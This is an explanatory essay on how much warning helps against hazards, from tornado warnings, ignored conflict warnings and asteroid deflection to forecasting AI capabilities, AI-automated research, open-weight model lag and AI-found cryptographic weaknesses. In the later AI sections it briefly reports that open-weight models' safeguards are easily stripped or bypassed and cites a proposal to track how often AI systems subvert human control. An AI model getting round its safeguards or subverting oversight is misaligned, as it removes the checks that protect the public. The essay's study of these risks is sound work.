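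In 2017 Congress told the government's weather agency to work towards predicting tornadoes more than an hour ahead. Bewley and colleagues found that the agency has no official measure of whether it is reducing deaths and does not assess how its warnings affect what people do. It therefore cannot tell whether longer warnings would save lives.

### What people do with more time

People say they want more notice than they need. For *A preliminary look at the social perspective of warn-on-forecast*, Hoekstra, Klockow and colleagues surveyed 320 visitors to the same center, who preferred 34 minutes on average. With an hour's notice instead of 15 minutes, they said, sheltering would be a lower priority, and slightly more of them would flee. Most said the situation would feel less life-threatening. Fleeing can be the worse choice because, according to Simmons, people are much more likely to be hurt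 or killed in a car than at home.

Krocak, Ripberger and colleagues asked roughly 2,800 US adults to imagine that a large tornado would hit in either four or eight hours (*The Impact of Hours of Advance Notice on Protective Action*). The answers were similar, but people given eight hours were more likely to wait and see, to be unsure what to do, or to do nothing. Some people given four hours said they would go straight to shelter, as if they had only minutes. The researchers suggest that people were relying on habits learned from short warnings, and would need to be taught how to use longer ones.

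Longer warnings can also mean more false alarms, because forecasters have to issue them on weaker evidence. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared areas by the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, they expected 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. They concluded that accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, or the reverse, would not reduce casualties.

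Cho and Kurdzo found an effect in the same direction, though their figures imply only about 6 percent more casualties for each 10-point rise in the ratio. Surveys of individuals give mixed evidence on whether people learn to ignore warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of severe weather. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. But most people thought false alarms were rare, and their beliefs about the ratio did not predict what they did, so something else about those counties may explain the difference.

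For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and found no link between a county's actual false alarm ratio and whether people took protective action. They note that Trainor and colleagues collected their data before most people received emergency alerts on their phones, which may be one reason the results differ. False alarms probably do some harm, but nobody has shown how much of that harm comes from people losing trust in warnings.

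### Leaders who are warned and do not act

Governments can also have plenty of time and not use it. In a 1997 report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, Alexander George and Jane Holl argued that governments often know a war may be coming but stay passive until it starts. One reason is that accepting a warning forces a leader to make a difficult decision, which gives the leader a motive to doubt the warning.

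By 1950, for example, the United States had withdrawn its combat troops from South Korea and left the country outside the line that Washington had publicly promised to defend. Officials who took reports of a possible invasion seriously would have had to reopen that policy. George and Holl also thought leaders hold back when a distant conflict seems to matter little to their own country, or when the available responses look costly and unlikely to work.

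In Rwanda, UN peacekeepers had far more warning than they needed for the response they planned. On January 11, 1994, their commander, Roméo Dallaire, told UN headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and a possible plan to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Dallaire intended to seize weapons within 36 hours. Headquarters forbade the raid, partly because it thought seizing weapons went beyond the force's mandate. A raid might not have prevented the genocide, which began 12 weeks later and killed at least half a million people. Two weeks into the genocide, the Security Council voted to cut the force from about 2,500 to 270.

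Hindsight makes such failures look simpler than they were, because officials also receive many warnings of wars that never happen. The political scientist Stephen Stedman argued in 1995 that supporters of preventive diplomacy overstated how well anyone could predict conflicts and understated the cost of preventing them. George and Holl proposed planning responses suited to uncertain warnings, so that leaders have options between a major intervention and doing nothing. The UN did something like this in Macedonia, where it stationed about 1,000 troops from 1993, before any fighting had started. The country stayed at peace until after they left in 1999, though nobody can prove that the troops were the reason.

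### Decades of notice

Governments have had more warning of climate change than of almost any other hazard. In 1979 a panel of US scientists led by Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 3°C, give or take 1.5. Verner Suomi, who introduced the panel's report, warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". In 2021 the UN's climate panel gave the same central estimate with a narrower range. Over those four decades, yearly fossil fuel emissions nearly doubled.

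Governments acted faster on the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy ozone, and countries agreed to limit the gases in 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole over Antarctica. Few companies made the gases, and substitutes were within reach. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, so replacing them was much harder, and each country would pay for its own cuts while sharing the benefit with everyone else. Climate policy had some success, since subsidies helped to cut the price of solar panels by about 90 percent in the 2010s, which made further cuts in emissions cheaper. But this came 30 years after Charney's estimate.

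An asteroid due in 30 years could produce a similar delay. The National Research Council's committee called the decision to start deflecting one "a sociopolitical decision, not a technical decision", and thought that politics might make it infeasible to prevent an impact. As long as the probability of impact is low, each government can reasonably leave the cost to the next one. But the committee expected strong public pressure to act once astronomers had predicted an impact in a particular inhabited place. Unlike climate change, the impact would also have a known date. Governments are therefore most likely to be indecisive in the early years, when a small push would still be enough to deflect the asteroid.

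### The deflection dilemma

One answer to indecision is to have deflection systems ready in advance, but the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro thought this could be more dangerous than the asteroids. In 1994 they argued that any technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Impacts that threaten civilization happen on average only once in several hundred thousand years, so a system kept ready for one would give many generations of governments and military officers a chance to misuse it.

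Close passes are also much more common than impacts. Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometers, so a system that can shift an asteroid by 15,000 kilometers could make any asteroid that passes within about 21,400 kilometers of Earth's center hit the planet. A circle of that radius has 11 times the area of Earth's disc, so for every asteroid already on course to hit, about ten more could be turned into weapons. With three times as long to act, the same push shifts an asteroid 45,000 kilometers and the number rises to more than 60, so more lead time helps an attacker as well as a defender. These figures ignore Earth's gravity and limits on the direction of the push.

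Critics replied that asteroids make poor weapons. An attacker would have to wait years for the impact, astronomers could notice the changed orbit, and other countries could push the asteroid away. A government able to do this could also build nuclear missiles, which arrive within the hour. Hitting a chosen country also takes far more precision than making an asteroid miss Earth. These replies are convincing if the attacker is a government that wants to defeat an enemy, but less so if it is a group that wants destruction and does not care where the asteroid lands.

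Sagan and Ostro favored finding and tracking asteroids first and building deflection systems only once there was a threat. The asteroid catalogue has since strengthened their case for the largest asteroids, because it contains none that needs deflecting and makes tampering with an orbit easier to detect. Their objection to building early applies most to a standing stock of nuclear deflectors, and much less to telescopes, scout spacecraft, or hardware that engineers design in advance but do not build.

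### Is preparation worth more than warning?

If people often waste warning, it may be better to spend money on preparations that work without it. Earthquakes are the best evidence for this view. In January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti killed more than 100,000 people. Six weeks later a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy and killed about 500 people. Neither population had useful warning of the shaking. The Haitian earthquake was much closer to a large city, but Chile had also enforced strict building rules for decades.

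The tornado data also suggest that preparation matters. Cho and Kurdzo estimate that a tornado would injure or kill 4.4 times as many people if everyone in its path lived in mobile homes as if nobody did. Not having a warning multiplies casualties by only about 2.3. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, people without a family emergency plan had less than half the odds of taking protective action.

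But many preparations work only if people have warning. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Forecasters had seen it coming, but the warning did little good without shelters. In 2007 Cyclone Sidr, a storm of at least similar strength, killed about 3,400. In between, the country had built shelters and trained tens of thousands of volunteers to spread warnings and help people evacuate. The shelters would have been useless in 2007 if people had not known when to go to them.

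Preparation can also make up for a shorter warning, as for a family living in a mobile home:

| Preparation | 5 minutes' warning | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm shelter 2 minutes away | Time to shelter | Time to shelter | Time to shelter |
| Public shelter 20 minutes away | Too late | Too late | Time, if they leave promptly |
| No shelter arranged | Must improvise | Must improvise | Must improvise, with more time |

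Lead time limits what the family can do, because they can't finish a 20-minute trip with 15 minutes' warning. Their preparations determine how much they can do within that limit, and their willingness to leave determines whether they do it. An hour's warning greatly helps a family that relies on a public shelter, but a family with its own shelter gains almost nothing from the extra time.

Tornado warnings already give many people time to reach shelter, so extra money may save more lives if spent on safe rooms rather than earlier warnings. For asteroids, finding the hazard has to come first, because nobody can strengthen every city against an impact that might happen anywhere, and a deflection mission needs a target.

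## How far ahead can a jump in AI capability be seen?

People can predict fairly well how fast AI models will improve overall. It is harder to predict when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, and harder still to predict whether progress will speed up sharply once AI systems do much of the research.

### Trends in overall progress

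The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power companies use to train leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. This growth gives some warning, because a company has to buy chips and build data centers before it can train a much bigger model, and outsiders can often see the construction.

More computing power also improves models in a predictable way, at least on average. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its error falls along a smooth curve as training grows. OpenAI accurately predicted the final error that GPT-4, released in 2023, would reach, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It could not predict every ability this way. On a test of judging whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out, bigger models did worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

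METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. A task's length is measured by how long it would take a skilled person. A model with a time horizon of five hours has an even chance on a task that would take a person five hours, though the model may finish much sooner. To estimate the time horizon, METR works out the length of a set of software and research tasks, runs the model on them, and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length.

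In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes at its release in 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes in late 2025. How fast the time horizon doubles depends on which years METR includes, and this makes a large difference to a forecast:

| Years included | Doubling time | Forecast one year after Opus 4.5 |
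|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted on January 14, 2026 that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. At a steady growth rate from 5 hours to 24, models would have reached 12 hours in late July, so within weeks of her forecast they were almost six months ahead of it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours, close to what the fastest trend in the table gives.

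Part of that miss may be measurement error. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of the longest tasks in the test. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single value.

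A steady trend in AI time horizons can hide changes in the real pace of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the doublings since then may represent more progress than the earlier ones.

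The tasks also favor the kind of work AI does best. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models kept improving exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer but did worse on tasks that need judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

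Performance on real work may differ even more from benchmark results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looked at the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. An extrapolation from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That was 133 times the figure OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 177 times Google's, which implies company figures of roughly 12 and 9 minutes.

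This comparison is probably too harsh. Critics object that some real tasks are impossible, and if more than a fifth are, no model can succeed 80 percent of the time at any task length. The gap looks much smaller at a lower success rate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They were good at checking training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the systems that run finished models. An average trend can therefore be roughly right but far off for a particular skill.

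### How fast particular skills have arrived

In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI would do on several tests a year later. Forecasters expected a best score of 12.7 percent by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems, but the actual score was 50.3 percent. Their forecast was closer for a broad exam of academic knowledge, where they predicted 57.1 percent and the actual score was 67.5 percent.

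Scores on newer tests have risen just as quickly:

| Test | Early score | Score in November 2026 | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8%, January 2025 | 74.2%, with tools | 22 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3%, May 2025 | 95.8% | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3%, standard setup | 8 months |

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan et al., January 2025) consists of very hard questions that experts wrote in many fields. The paper said that models could plausibly pass 50 percent by the end of 2025. In July 2025 xAI reported 44 percent for Grok 4 Heavy with tools, so the forecast was about right. Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the rise comes from tools, which the models in the original paper did not have.

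In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. People could solve all of the puzzles when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a score of 70.3 percent on the standard setup, which ARC Prize verified, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

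In March nobody could have drawn a trend line for ARC-AGI-3. A model one small improvement away from solving a puzzle scores zero, the same as a model that is years away. Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, 30 points more than with the standard one. If a test of a dangerous skill used an unsuitable setup, a low score could make people think they had more time than they did.

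These jumps make progress look more sudden than it was. Test makers usually choose problems that current models fail, so the first scores are low, and developers then have a reason to work on those problems. Harmful skills usually have no public score to watch, and companies have less reason to advertise them.

### Are sudden abilities an illusion?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were close to random guessing at simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply once models reached that size.

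Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If each digit is right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, the score goes from 3 to 33 to 77 percent, so steady improvement in the underlying skill can look like a jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, GPT-3's improvement looked smooth. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities they found in a large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

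This is less reassuring for a dangerous skill, because harm often depends on complete success. Suppose a cyberattack takes 30 steps and a single mistake ruins it.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

The model improves by only nine points at each step, yet the attack goes from nearly always failing to usually succeeding. The jump is real for the victim, even if a smoother score would have shown gradual progress. But someone measuring the individual steps would have expected it. In practice a model can often recover from a mistake, so the whole attack may start to work earlier than the table suggests.

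Later work supported both sides. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models stayed at chance level until their general prediction error fell below a certain threshold, even when the researchers used smooth scores. Also in 2024, Snell and colleagues gave small models a little extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and extrapolated from the results. In some cases they could predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. Four times the computing power is about a year of progress at the growth rate Epoch AI estimated. But Snell and colleagues used standard language tests, and their method would give less notice if an ability came from a new training technique instead of a larger model.

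### When AI does AI research

A trend gives good warning only while the pace of progress holds. Suppose a dangerous ability is 24 months away at the usual pace. If research doubles in speed, the ability arrives in 12 months. If research doubles in speed again halfway there, the ability arrives in 9 months, because the first half takes 6 months and the second takes 3. Passing a law or training inspectors still takes as long as before. If those responses need 18 months, their urgency ratio rises from 0.75 to 2.

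AI companies now use their models to develop the next ones. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a reason for caution. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

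OpenAI reports similar changes. Its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than measures such as the amount of code, because research has other bottlenecks.

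The strongest evidence about the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff saw internal data and interviewed Anthropic employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The public evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. The index also includes unreleased models, and Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is hard to see without them. People outside the company would therefore have noticed the acceleration later.

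Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If the two have contributed equally and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labor. Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises the guess to about 10 because the easy discoveries also run out faster.

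Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic staff informally report, but such reports are weak support. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate their own speedup.

Fast progress need not turn into runaway progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes the claim that AI will soon be able to do all AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson thinks METR's findings strongly support the first claim and moderately support the second. The twofold speedup rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop extra labor from helping at all, but the shortage could still limit progress later, when AI researchers have far more ideas than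 they can test.

### What could be measured

Governments cannot judge from benchmarks alone how far AI research and development has been automated. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking what happens inside companies: the share of research spending that goes to computing instead of people, how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems subvert human control. They also want companies to measure whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Because no single metric is reliable, they recommend using several together and reporting the sensitive ones confidentially to governments.

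Governments could then act at an agreed threshold, as astronomers do when an asteroid's chance of impact passes 1 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that planners rethink any assumption of slow progress if AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. If Anthropic's share kept growing by about four percentage points a month, it would pass 50 percent in February 2027, though work that Claude leads under supervision may not count as automated.

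Anthropic already has its own threshold, which is met when AI causes progress to reach twice the fastest earlier sustained rate. The company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic holds most of the data. For asteroid 2024 YR4, three monitoring centers could independently calculate the risk from shared observations.

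### Forecasts from 2027 to 2047

Current forecasts differ by decades, partly because they concern different things.

| Forecaster | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that a company would choose over its whole human research staff | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (the company's goal) |
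| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | AI that does most economically valuable work as well as people | 2030s |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 (median) |

Sarma and colleagues collected the estimates in the third and last rows in early 2026. The survey dates from 2023, before most of the progress described here. Erdil gave the 2040 estimate in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. In the same debate, Erdil gave a 20 percent chance that AI research will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

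Some good evidence supports the expectation of slower progress. Naam notes that from June to October 2026, the length of task OpenAI's models reliably complete inside the company grew far more slowly than the fast forecasts imply. This conflicts less with METR's findings than it seems to, because METR studied Anthropic, which may be ahead, and because progress can double in speed while models are still unreliable at long tasks. Still, if human judgment remains the bottleneck, research could speed up severalfold and then level off.

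Forecasters have also been wrong in both directions. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a time horizon of eight hours by then. METR later estimated that GPT-5, the newest model at the time, had a time horizon of about three and a half hours. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR found far more.

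The AI Futures Project's record is similar. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, described AI taking over research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75 percent. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* their dates had hardly changed.

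Less than three months later, METR's report changed these forecasts a great deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario they had written. In August, the one who expected AI to surpass human researchers soonest had given a 50 percent chance of it happening before 2029. By November 10, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, between 7 weeks and 14 months away. If they are right, a company has enough time to change its plans, but most governments need longer to write a major law and put it into effect.

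## How long does a new AI capability stay in a few hands?

Even when nobody has forecast a dangerous AI skill, most people who might misuse it cannot do so at first, because only the company that trained the model has it and other developers need months to catch up. AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During it, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The buffer is therefore the intervention time for any defense that must be in place before the skill spreads.

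An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), describes what such preparation could include. It distinguishes controlling which AI capabilities exist and who gets them from adjusting the rest of society to cope with them. This is like the difference between cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate. For example, if a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up their passwords, the company can make staff contact details harder to find, train people to recognize the emails, and keep false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less.

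Bernardi and colleagues thought adaptation would become more important as AI became cheaper to develop. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models, each using more computing power than GPT-3 had. A rule that covered every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually have to cover small firms and perhaps individuals.

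Toner illustrates the same argument with uranium. If the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors would at first watch only enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Governments can track the most powerful AI systems because training them takes enormous data centers. But the skill needed to help a novice attack a power grid is fixed, and each year AI systems can reach it with less computing power.

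### How far behind the copies are

The buffer usually ends when an open-weight model has the capability, because anyone can download the model and small teams can cheaply remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each major open-weight model trails the first public proprietary model to match its general capability score. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so by December 3 it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

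Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the best open-weight model matched the hacking skills of the leading closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lag further, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that they were a year or less behind the frontier.

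These figures are measured from a model's public release. Its developer may have had the capability for months before that, so the full buffer can be longer, but defenders outside the company can use the extra time only if the company tells them about it.

The buffer can also end early. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model on request, and the model leaked online a week later. Competitors can copy a model's skills by training on its outputs, a method called distillation. The US think tank CNAS (2026) warns about Chinese models that can replicate the hacking abilities of American ones. Toner adds that someone may invent a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

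### How fast a skill gets cheaper

Price also limits who can use a capability, and how often. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's research on five tests of math, science and games such as chess. The lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year. On a test of PhD-level science, the cost of reaching 75 percent fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

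If a task costs $1,000 today and the price falls 13-fold a year, it will cost $1 in about 2.7 years (ln 1,000 / ln 13).

How long a capability stays in a few hands depends heavily on how fast its price falls. *The Price of Progress* estimates a slower fall, and cites earlier work that found very different rates on two sets of math problems.

| Yearly fall in price | Basis | Time from $1,000 to $1 |
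|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | One set of contest math problems | 5.9 years |
| 5-fold | *The Price of Progress* (2025), low end | 4.3 years |
| 10-fold | *The Price of Progress*, high end | 3.0 years |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye | 2.7 years |
| 24.5-fold | Another set of math problems | 2.2 years |

The price also falls fastest at first. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year initially, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily in between, the $1,000 task costs roughly $30 after one year, instead of $77 with a constant 13-fold annual fall. The task still takes nearly three years to reach $1. More of the fall therefore comes while defenders are still preparing.

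None of the five tests measures hacking or biology. Real attacks also involve failed attempts, checking, and equipment that AI does not make cheaper. Companies may sell access below cost to win customers, so prices can fall faster than the technology improves.

A high price mostly limits how many times an attacker can try, but it does not stop one who is willing to pay. A criminal with $10,000 can run a $1,000 task ten times today and 10,000 times once it costs $1.

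### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model that could build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to attack it. Through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of organizations, including Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

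Defenders had a head start of about five months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, reports that they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by the time the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is also good at building exploits on its own. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, and none of them worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its comparison calls for caution, but a US government testing center also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

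In *Beyond Glasswing* (June 2026), Ee and Kraprayoon criticized Anthropic's scheme for doing little beyond granting access. They had proposed a similar scheme a year before Anthropic's. AI had made software flaws much easier to find than to fix. Programmers have to test each fix, and the people who run the software have to install it without breaking anything. Suppose a model finds 10,000 flaws, programmers can fix 1,000 a month, and after five months attackers get a model that can find the same flaws. Half of them would still be unfixed.

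The first partners were also mostly large American firms that already had good security. Hospitals, water utilities and ports often have old systems and few security staff, so Ee and Kraprayoon wanted governments to decide who needed help first, pay for suitable tools, and send engineers to install them. They compared a buffer without this work to China's "zero Covid" policy. China kept the virus out for about two years, but many elderly people remained unvaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended.

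They also expected open-weight models to trail by about eight months, based on past trends. GLM-5.3 arrived about three months sooner than that, so anyone who had planned around the estimate had less time to prepare.

OpenAI preferred to give more defenders access, at levels that varied by user. By September it had also become more restrictive. OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

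### Weaknesses in cryptography

Programmers can fix most software flaws with a patch, but a flaw in the mathematics of an encryption method means replacing the method everywhere. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses affect some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

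The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that are designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Eight large technology companies endorsed the advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their part in the discovery, but withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods they had used and the exact dates they found the weaknesses. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

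Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and one on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing the details gave attackers nothing to exploit.

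Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the newer standards over several years. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, at most about seven months after the announcement, and sooner for critical systems. If other developers need 3 to 7 months to repeat the discovery, as the lags above suggest, the urgency ratio is between 1 and 2.3.

This range is rough. Open-weight models could take longer, because the models that found the weaknesses are not public yet. But two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third may be close. The announcement urged defenders to hurry, but it also gives others a reason to look.

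Most organizations will take longer to switch methods than two of the world's leading AI companies. In 2005 researchers announced an attack on SHA-1, a method for checking that data is genuine. The main web browsers kept accepting it for website certificates until 2017, the year another team carried out the first practical attack. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST proposed phasing out vulnerable public-key methods by 2035. Even an organization that finishes in two years would take more than three times as long as a seven-month buffer. If the weaknesses affect the methods that keep messages secret, anyone who recorded encrypted traffic before the switch may still be able to read it.

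The companies argue that finding such weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Their case is persuasive here because a replacement already exists, but it would be less persuasive if the new standards had the same flaw and defenders had nothing to switch to.

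### How much time access controls buy

Some people want to indefinitely prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed tracking advanced chips, securing the files of the most dangerous models, and building safeguards into those models. Toner supports delaying the spread, but thinks that trying to prevent it permanently would require more and more surveillance and still fail.

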